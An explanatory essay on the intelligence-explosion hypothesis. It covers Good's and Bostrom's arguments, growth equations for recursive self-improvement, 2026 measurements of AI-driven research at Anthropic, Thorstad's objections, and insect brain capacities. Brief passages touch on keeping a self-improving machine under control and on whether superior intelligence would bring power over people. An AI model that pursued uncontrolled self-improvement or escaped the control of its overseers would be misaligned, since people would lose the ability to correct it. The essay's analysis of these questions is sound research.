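# The intelligence explosion and the gap between human and artificial minds, compared with the gap between insects and humans

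## What is claimed about self-improving AI and human minds

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that happens because each artificial intelligence (AI) system helps build a more capable successor. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether one could happen. Some who think it could also think it would end with machines whose thinking exceeds a person's by about as much as a person's exceeds an insect's. Someone can hold either view without the other, because a fast rise might stop a little above the cleverest people, and a mind far above people might develop over a century without an explosion.

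### Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine "could design even better machines". He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

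Good's original argument is a couple of sentences long and needs a little more than he wrote. If people design the first ultraintelligent machine, then by definition it can design a second machine better than any people could design, and therefore better than itself. To get a third, the second machine must outdo the first machine's best work. Good's definition doesn't guarantee this, because it compares machines only with people. The argument has to assume that a more intelligent machine is always a good enough designer to improve on itself. That seems plausible for a few rounds and much less clear for a hundred. Even if every machine improves on the last, the improvements might shrink, so that their total never passes some limit, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1.

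Good was more confident in these claims than most later writers, but he was wrong about the date. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage with a condition that some shorter quotations omit. The first such machine is the last invention people need ever make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good still wrote that human survival depends on building one early.

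Later versions of the argument start from a weaker assumption than a machine that beats everyone at everything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from a "seed AI", a program that may be worse than people at most things but is good at coding and AI research. It designs an improved version of itself, the improved version designs a better one, and so on. Bostrom calls this loop recursive self-improvement. He writes that "under some conditions" it might run long enough to end in superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify.

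Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe four routes to superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind: enlarging existing kinds of system, finding a new kind, combining many systems into large collectives, and recursive improvement. All four could happen at once. They treat recursive improvement as a matter of degree. An AI system that prepares better training data for its successor is already doing part of it, and they think this is plausibly happening now. They informally measure superintelligence against a large organisation of people, which is harder to outperform than any one person. Even so, they warn against assuming that a superintelligence would be omnipotent, or certain to cure ageing or restore the climate.

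### A beetle or a worm

Good did not indicate how far machines would surpass us, but Bostrom offers a rough comparison. He writes that it "might be closer to the mark" to call a superintelligence smart in the way "an average human being is smart compared with a beetle or a worm". He thinks the more natural comparison, between a great scientist and the rest of us, understates the gap.

Reviewers have reported that sentence carelessly. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, says that Bostrom compares a man with a mouse. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in a review also called *Superintelligence*, recalls the comparison as being with a mouse or a bacterium, and adds that the same example appears in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about the dangers of AI well before Bostrom's book. The choice of organism matters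 because a mouse is a mammal whose brain follows much the same plan as ours, a bacterium has no brain, and a beetle has a small brain that is organised differently. Both reviewers also leave out the word "might", which Bostrom used to hedge the claim.

He bases the comparison on a list of advantages that digital minds could have. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through some two billion cycles, about ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while computer parts can communicate at the speed of light. People can hold and use only four or five items at once in working memory, and a machine's working memory could be much larger. Programmers can copy and edit software, and copies of a program can exchange what they have learned. A machine might also have dedicated circuitry for engineering or business strategy, as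 people have for vision.

These figures make a big gap plausible, but it might not resemble the gap between a person and a beetle. Beetle and human neurons run at broadly similar speeds, so the difference between the two minds must come from something else, such as the number of neurons and the way they connect. Raw speed is therefore the least relevant item on the list to the beetle comparison, although it is the best supported. Larger working memory and new mental circuitry are much more relevant, but Bostrom is speculating about what they would do for a mind.

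Bostrom does not put a number on the gap between human and superintelligent minds. Right after comparing it to the gap between a beetle and a human, he imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455, and says we would have no idea what it could actually do. It might have special tricks for intelligence tests and not much else.

Davis raised a different objection, that even if the gap in intelligence is that large, a matching gap in power does not follow. Davis suggests that the machine might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse. Brains grew a great deal over the long period before humans appeared, without any gain in power close to the one humans made. The objection does not affect the beetle comparison, which concerns thinking, but anyone who wants to conclude that a more intelligent machine would have control over us needs a further argument.

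### Three ways to be smarter

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A working copy of a human brain on a computer, sped up ten thousand times, could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together vastly outperform any mind or organisation that exists today. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet like ours with a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Its intelligence would be at least as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

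A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, another post from the same reading group, objected to MegaEarth. The commenter argued that the world may now have a thousand times as many composers as it did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, with better training, but does not have a thousand Mozarts. The commenter blamed organisation, because people in a field can only notice and absorb so much work. Others replied that the pioneers had already made the easy discoveries. Nobody in the exchange had data to decide between these explanations, but under either one, extra minds would add less than their number suggests.

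Quality is the form of superintelligence that matters most for the comparison with insects, and Bostrom also uses animals to argue for it. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their heads than we do, ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins. Yet none of these animals has developed anything close to human language or long-term planning, so Bostrom concludes that much of human achievement depends on particular features of the human brain. If so, some further set of features might give a machine a similar advantage over us.

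A machine would count as a quality superintelligence if it were as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. The beetle comparison describes a much larger gap, and it is a guess about how far past that threshold a machine might go. One could find the chimpanzee comparison credible and still think the beetle one fanciful.

### A large gap and a gap in kind

The beetle comparison combines two claims, that the gap would be very large and that it would be a gap in kind. Either can be true without the other. A mind that thinks just as an ordinary person does, but ten thousand times faster, would be very far ahead without differing in kind. People with congenital amusia, one of Bostrom's examples, cannot recognise a simple tune but are normal in most other respects. They lack a whole ability that most people have, yet nobody would say that their minds are enormously far from everyone else's.

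People who argue over whether minds differ "in kind" often mean different things by the phrase. They may mean a difference in reach, where one mind can solve problems that the other could not solve in any feasible amount of time. A person with a pencil and the right tables can work out the date of the next solar eclipse, but a beetle could not do it even in a million years. Because this definition depends on feasible time, a mind can gain reach through speed alone, without thinking in a new way. If a problem would take a human thinker ten million years, a copy of that thinker running a million times faster would finish in ten.

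Two minds differ in structure when one uses operations or representations that the other lacks. A honeybee returning from foraging can dance to show the direction and distance of a patch of flowers. A person can also say that the flowers were there yesterday, that they will be gone by Friday, or that whoever reported them was lying. The dance has no known equivalent of tense, denial, or a statement about another statement. However, a mind with a different structure does not necessarily have greater reach. Bostrom points out that the first working aeroplanes did not flap their wings. A machine could likewise do what people do by quite different means and achieve no more than they do.

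Two minds can also differ in understanding, meaning that one has thoughts the other cannot grasp even when someone explains them. For example, no one could explain to wasps nesting under the eaves of a house that the house has been sold. This is a stronger condition than a difference in reach. Many people can follow a proof they would never have found. The mathematician who found it has greater reach than they do, but they can understand her thoughts when she explains them.

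Bostrom's description of the hardest problems covers all three without separating them. He writes that there may be problems only a quality superintelligence could solve, because they need "new representational frameworks" too deep or too complicated for people "to discover or use effectively". A machine might still teach people a framework they could not discover, but if they could not use it even after being taught, they would be in the position of the wasps. His evidence, from animals and from people with specific deficits, shows that minds can lack whole abilities that other minds have. It cannot show that there are important abilities every human lacks, and Bostrom offers that only as a possibility.

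The comparison with wasps is imperfect. People and AI systems already explain things to each other in ordinary language, which people and wasps cannot do. Bostrom also distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building something else. On the indirect measure, he puts present-day people in the same class as superintelligences, provided that people can eventually build one. Beetles have no similar prospect of building a person. Good's argument begins with people designing the first machine, so anyone who relies on it already assumes that people have an ability beetles lack.

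All of these comparisons concern cognition in a fairly narrow sense. Bostrom ranks animal minds below human ones by their performance on complex tasks that matter to humans, and he remarks that a zebrafish's intelligence suits its needs very well. His definition of superintelligence leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious. It might outthink everyone alive and feel nothing. Comparisons of problem-solving also do not rule out that a beetle feels a good deal. Whether either of them matters morally, and how much, is a separate question.

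## How self-improvement could compound, and where it would stop

Bostrom's seed AI gets better by doing AI research. In a present-day company, this would roughly mean putting thousands of copies of a model to work writing code and running experiments. Some copies look for ways to train a model with less computing power. Others clean up training data, or rewrite the software that runs the model so that each answer costs less. After a few months, the company uses what they found to train a new model, which may solve problems the old one could not or do the same work at a tenth of the price. Either way, the company has more research labour than before, and it sets the new model to work on the next one.

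Each round of self-improvement adds labour but makes good ideas harder to find, because the AI copies have already found the easier ones. Progress speeds up if the labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster, even when AI systems do all of the work.

### The growth equation

Economists who model this loop mostly start from one equation:

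dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of the AI's ability, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r is the strength of the feedback, or how much improvement speeds up when a better AI does the research.

If r is 1, an AI that is twice as good improves twice as fast, and A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If r is 0, a better AI improves no faster than a worse one, and A grows in a straight line. Values between 0 and 1 give growth between these two. For example, if r is 1/2, A grows roughly as the square of the time. If r is above 1, A reaches what mathematicians call a singularity, meaning that it passes every finite value before a definite date.

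Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r = 1, doublings come at regular intervals. If r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. If r = 1.3, each takes about 19% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only a little over five times as long as the first.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains where r comes from in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that technology, A, grows according to dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work and spending time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, accounts for ideas getting harder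 to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, β keeps growth slower than exponential.

AI changes this because, if AI systems do the research, labour no longer depends on the number of people. Labour L is then the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A with which the AI uses it. Putting L = CA into Jones's formula gives dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β). If C stays fixed, δC^λ is the constant k, and r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent rises by λ because better AI supplies more labour, and falls by β because ideas become harder to find.

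So r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.3 and growth in the model explodes. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.7 and growth slows down. Nobody knows either number well enough to be confident which case applies.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects A to become infinite. People who use the models claim only that the curve fits for a while before something intervenes. Because the growth is so fast, a model that fits for only a couple of years might still cover an enormous range of capability.

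### Why the length of each step matters

Self-improvement happens in steps, although the equation treats it as continuous. A company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and get that system working before the system can contribute to further improvements. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Those steps are too short to hear, so a smooth equation describes the howl well enough, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

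Ord uses "generation time" for the time one pass around the loop takes. If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, A stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of passes fit in before then and each adds a finite amount, however large. For example, if each pass adds A^2, the smooth equation gives a singularity, but steps of fixed length give double-exponential growth, in which the number of digits in A grows exponentially.

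Ord proves that growth is unbounded in finite time if and only if two conditions hold. The gains must add up to more than any limit, and the generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many passes to fit into a finite period. Generation times can shrink towards zero too slowly for this. If the first pass takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the first hundred passes take just over five years, but the total time grows without limit, so the passes are never all complete.

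Ord illustrates how sharp the border is with two imaginary loops. In the first, the nth pass takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 of a unit and adds just 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity. If the units are years, though, that singularity is about a century away, and the first loop is vastly ahead for almost all of that century, so a loop without a singularity can still be fast.

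The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 that Ord uses to show the effect of generation time. Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years. If AI systems took over the research behind those doublings, and ran on the computers they were improving, each doubling would make the researchers twice as fast and halve the time to the next one. The first five doublings would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a total of 46.5 months, and make computers 32 times as fast. The remaining doublings, infinitely many, would all fit into the next month and a half.

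Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the chips. The sixth doubling then takes a month instead of about three weeks, and so does every doubling after it. At month 48, when Solomonoff's machines would have become infinitely fast, these machines are 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed keeps growing exponentially, with twelve doublings a year multiplying it by 4,096, but it never becomes infinite.

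Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory, in seconds. But a scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

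Ord thinks it plausible that growth would start out exponential at the pace of human research, then speed up as automation shortens each pass. Once passes could not get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential and eventually level off at some ceiling. Someone watching the middle of this might see monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and conclude that a singularity was coming. That pattern is faster than exponential, but it would never produce a singularity if it continued. Ord doesn't find this reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would deliver a decade of progress every year.

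### Cheaper labour and smarter minds

In the equation L = CA, A stands for how efficiently an AI does research, not how intelligent it is, so growth in A means more researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says much of the recent work is about it. A company whose AI became a million times cheaper to run could run a million times as many copies. It would have something like Bostrom's MegaEarth, which might be a formidable research organisation, but none of its members would be smarter. Ord regards these models as a lower bound, because the copies could also work on making their successors more intelligent. He says there is still no model of rising intelligence itself.

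If quality is interchangeable with quantity, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that implausible and splits A into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

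In Tadepalli's model, progress with a fixed stock of computers and people can accelerate indefinitely only if efficiency and capability both rise fast enough. If only efficiency rises, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If only capability rises, the company has to divide the same computing power among more and more tasks. The model is a clear improvement on counting students, but it doesn't describe an AI with abilities that no human researcher has, as the beetle comparison would require. It measures capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, so an AI at the maximum of 100% could do everything human researchers do, and the equations cover nothing beyond that.

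There is also a difficulty with Good's assumption that each machine can design a better one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, separates an agent from its "improver", the procedure that proposes changes to the agent, tests them and decides which to keep. Gains compound only if the improver gets better too, but an agent can keep getting better at its tasks while its improver stays the same. Engineers can therefore record repeated gains without any evidence that the next one will come more easily.

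### Ceilings

Ord lists several limits at which growth might level off, some much lower than others. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts, would lose a game if it started from a bad enough position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. A lower limit is the most intelligence that a given stock of matter and energy can support. Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and spreading to others would be slow.

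Other limits come from current technology. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip it runs on. Training data could also be a limit, because much of what people know has never been put into words. Self-improvement might also stop before reaching any of these limits, because of some weakness in the AI that began it. Ord complains that people who discuss intelligence explosions often tacitly assume that growth stops only at the first of these limits, and then reason about a perfectly rational machine. An explosion could stop well short of that, and two explosions that began with different systems might stop at different levels.

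If growth stays exponential, machines can reach even a high ceiling quickly. In Solomonoff's example with a one-month minimum, they reach a ceiling of a thousand times their starting speed in month 52, after ten doublings. They reach a ceiling of a trillion times their starting speed after forty doublings, before the end of the seventh year. We can therefore infer very little from the speed of an explosion about how far above people it would end.

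The room for improvement also depends on what the loop can change. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, distinguished three kinds of intelligence explosion: one that improves only software, one that also improves chip technology, and one that also builds more chip factories. Software loops are quick because they need no new buildings. Building factories is slow, but they could eventually draw on far more energy. The Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the energy supply could double about 31 more times between using all the sunlight that reaches Earth and using the Sun's whole output. Nobody could build solar collectors on that scale in 31 months, so near this limit physical construction would make the generation time long again.

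Experiments may slow self-improvement much earlier. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models research as picking hypotheses from a pool and testing them one at a time. Intelligence is the probability that a researcher goes straight to the best hypothesis instead of picking at random. Every test takes the same time, regardless of the researcher's intelligence. If one hypothesis in ten is worth testing, a researcher who goes straight to the best one 10% of the time makes a useful choice in 19% of tests. One who does so 90% of the time makes a useful choice in 91%, and so is almost five times as fast. However rare good hypotheses become, the advantage never exceeds ninefold, the ratio between 90% and 10%. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who never picks badly takes about 95 times as long when each test takes 100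 times as long.

The ninefold cap depends more on how Luuk set up the example than on any fact about science. The brighter researcher chooses better from the same pool of hypotheses but can't add new ones or design one experiment that replaces ten. If the slower researcher goes straight to the best hypothesis only once in a thousand tries, the cap rises to almost a thousandfold. Luuk's point about testing time is stronger. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, however clever the person who designed it. Luuk accepts that purely digital work avoids much of this delay, and AI research is mostly digital. But some AI experiments are slow too, because a company may have to train a full-scale model to learn whether an idea works at that scale.

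### Measurements of the loop in 2026

Until recently the debate about self-improvement relied on equations, but by 2026 AI companies were using their own models for so much of their research that they could start to measure the self-improvement loop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a fairly detailed account in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

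In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In July, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calculated what writing eight times as much code could mean. If extra code is of little use without other work to match it, researchers must have cut back their coding time, so they must code at least 23 times as fast to write eight times as much. Their overall output would still rise only 2.75-fold. If extra code can replace almost any other research work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a 4.2-fold rise in code per hour would explain the eightfold increase.

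Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff working five times as fast would roughly double the pace of progress. It is very sceptical of Anthropic's earlier estimate that a doubling would take about ten times more help from AI than Anthropic was observing.

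To measure progress directly, a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing budgets and staff surveys for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

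Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's staff sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people still supervised the work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

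The gains from self-improvement are largest where a computer can check the result. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The test covers one small, well-specified job, and Anthropic cautions against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) found a similar pattern across 1,250 papers. Self-improvement works best with a strict outside check, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, and worst when the only check is the model's own judgment. In nearly all the papers, people still audit the outcome.

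Choosing what to work on has no such check, and the evidence on it is thinner. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

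In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had, in a week, closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

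Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He may be right, but a doubled pace doesn't establish it. If AI makes researchers twice as productive but no more than that, the pace doubles once and stays there. In the growth equation, k has gone up and r is unchanged. An explosion requires each improvement to shorten the wait for the next. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited stretch of growth can settle the matter without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, although returns that rise with A are some evidence for an explosion.

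### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this would require a great deal of sustained growth, that such a striking claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it. His argument is compatible with smaller gains, such as a laboratory working twice as fast.

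One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. Computer chips kept improving exponentially for decades, but only because the industry kept adding researchers. By one well-known estimate, each doubling now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, machines might have to do more and more of it just to keep improving at the same rate.

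The growth equation allows for this through β. The history of chips is good reason to think that β is above zero, but it doesn't show whether β is greater than λ in AI research. Economists have tried to estimate that more directly by measuring how many times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles. Some of them also call this ratio r, and though it differs from the exponent in the equation, it has the same threshold of 1. If the ratio is above 1, each round of research adds more than enough labour to carry out the next.

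Tadepalli collects the published estimates for efficiency. One from computer chess is 0.83, two from computer vision are 1.2 and 1.26, and one from language models is 1.89. Tadepalli's own is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for capability is higher, at 3.45, but its interval also includes values below 1. When Tadepalli draws values at random from the plausible ranges, both efficiency and capability exceed the threshold in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, since the ranges come from noisy data about past research, mostly done by people. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown the returns to be high enough, but these estimates don't establish that they are too low either.

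Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. For example, if AI does 90% of a job instantly and people do the remaining 10% at the old speed, the whole job goes ten times as fast, and improving the AI further doesn't speed it up. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic met a mild case of it once Claude was writing most of the code and the company could not review code quickly enough.

A shortage of computing power could be harder to overcome than a shortage of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several ways in which computing power might run short, since a laboratory needs it to run its AI researchers, carry out their experiments and train the next model. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra thinking can make up for a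 lack of computers. If it is high, a laboratory with plenty of good researchers can manage with few computers. If it is zero, research needs labour and computers in fixed proportions, so a laboratory short of computers gains nothing by adding researchers.

Whitfill and Wu's answer depends on what counts as an experiment. In their baseline model, labour replaces computing power easily, and a software explosion looks feasible. When they account for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, the elasticity of substitution between the two falls to about zero, and more intelligence achieves little without more computers. They had limited data and don't claim to know which model is right. Much seems to depend on whether small experiments can show what will work in a very large model. Tadepalli's 49% leaves out this problem, because the model behind it covers only the computers that run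 the AI researchers. Anyone who thinks Whitfill and Wu's second model is better should expect an explosion from software alone to be less likely than Tadepalli's results suggest.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence that self-improvement could continue. But a year is short compared with the growth Thorstad has in mind, since growing by orders of magnitude would mean getting past every bottleneck that came up along the way. Anthropic addresses one possible bottleneck, the judgement to choose good research problems. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well, so each person could direct far more work even if Claude never acquired good judgement. Amdahl's law still applies, though, because the people directing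 the work would eventually limit how fast it could go.

Thorstad also points to physical limits, which make endless growth impossible. Defenders of an intelligence explosion agree, but their argument only requires the limit to be far enough away. Of the limits Ord lists, those of current chips, current neural networks and available data are a much more serious problem for that argument than the energy of the Sun.

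Finally, Thorstad doubts that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. Over several decades, computing power grew exponentially while the ratings of chess programs rose roughly in a straight line. If intelligence behaves the same way, even an explosion in computing power might bring only steady progress. Ord replies to arguments of this type by pointing out that chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed amount, so a straight line on the Elo scale is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Ord doesn't consider the odds a truer measure than the rating. Without an agreed scale for intelligence, the chess record supports neither Thorstad's conclusion nor the opposite one.

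## What insect brains can and cannot do

Bostrom compares the gap between artificial and human minds to the gap between humans and insects, so judging his comparison requires knowing how capable insects are. His example was a beetle or a worm, but most of the relevant experiments are on bees, which will fly back and forth to a test site all day for sugar water. Bees may well be among the cleverest insects, and nobody has tested most of the others, so the gap between a person and a beetle could be wider than the gap between a person and a bee.

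### Neuron counts

The most exact count of neurons in an insect brain is for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the entire brain of one adult female from electron-microscope images. Software traced the neurons, and people, some of them volunteers, corrected its mistakes. The map, hosted by the FlyWire project, contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the points where one neuron signals to another. *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) reports a higher count of about 199,000 neurons, obtained by breaking fly brains down into a uniform liquid and counting the nuclei in it.

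The original honeybee count comes from Witthöft's *Absolute Anzahl und Verteilung der Zellen im Hirn der Honigbiene* (1967). Witthöft cut one worker's brain into thin slices, used a microscope to draw the cell nuclei on paper, counted those in one half of the brain and doubled the result. The total was 851,458 cells, give or take 15%. A little over 5% were glia, which support the neurons, so the worker had roughly 810,000 neurons.

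The usual estimate for a human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces this figure to a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues, who examined only four brains, from men aged 50 to 71. Goriely calculates that, with such a small sample, the average for men of that age could plausibly be between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five older women and found an average of about 67 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. On any of these figures, a person has something like a hundred thousand times as many neurons as a honeybee, so the uncertainty hardly matters for this comparison.

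Insect brains also vary widely in size. According to the review *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a cockroach has about 1.2 million neurons in its brain, while the smallest beetles and wasps have about 10,000 brain cells or fewer. One species of wasp has only 215 brain neurons with a nucleus. Insects this small, no bigger than an amoeba, can still fly and find mates. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons in total, so "a beetle or a worm" covers a wide range of neuron counts.

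### What bigger brains add

Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven, who study insect behaviour and nervous systems, argued in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009) that a brain with a hundred thousand times as many neurons as another doesn't necessarily do very different things. A large animal needs a larger brain partly because it has a larger body. Its neurons must be bigger to carry signals over longer distances, and it has more muscle to control and larger sense organs to serve. An eye with more light receptors, for example, needs more copies of the circuit that processes each point of the image. The extra copies let the animal see finer detail without giving it a new way of seeing.

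Chittka and Niven think much of the increase in brain size is repetition of this kind. It makes the senses more precise and lets the brain do more at once and store more memories. They doubt that these gains produce the new kinds of behaviour people tend to credit to big brains, and suggest that how circuits connect may matter more. In Stolte (2021), *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, the neuroscientist Wulfila Gronenberg makes the similar point that a small insect may have one neuron or a few for a function where a vertebrate uses thousands.

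Witthöft's counts include an example from within a single species, the honeybee. A drone, or male, has about 1.2 million brain cells, over 40% more than a worker. But workers find the flowers, remember the routes and perform the dances, while drones do little besides look for queens to mate with. Two-thirds of the drone's cells are in the optic lobes, which process vision. Outside those lobes, the worker has slightly more cells than the drone, including more in the mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain most closely involved in learning and memory.

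This is a good reason not to infer intelligence from a neuron count, but a weaker reason to think that a larger brain never makes new abilities possible. An animal that can store more information and compare more things at once may solve problems that a smaller-brained animal could not solve in any feasible time, even if both brains use the same circuits.

### The digger wasp

For a long time the best-known story about insect minds was about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there while she goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in to feed her young. In the nineteenth century the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short way off while a wasp was inside. When she came out, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect the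 burrow again. Fabre moved the cricket forty times, and she inspected the burrow again each time.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is actually a fixed routine. In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer reviewed the original observations and found that they were less clear than the story suggests. Fabre himself described another group of wasps that stopped repeating the routine after two or three attempts and dragged the cricket straight in. Later experiments, the last published in 1985, also had mixed results. Some wasps repeated the routine endlessly some of the time, but the retellings left out the wasps that didn't.

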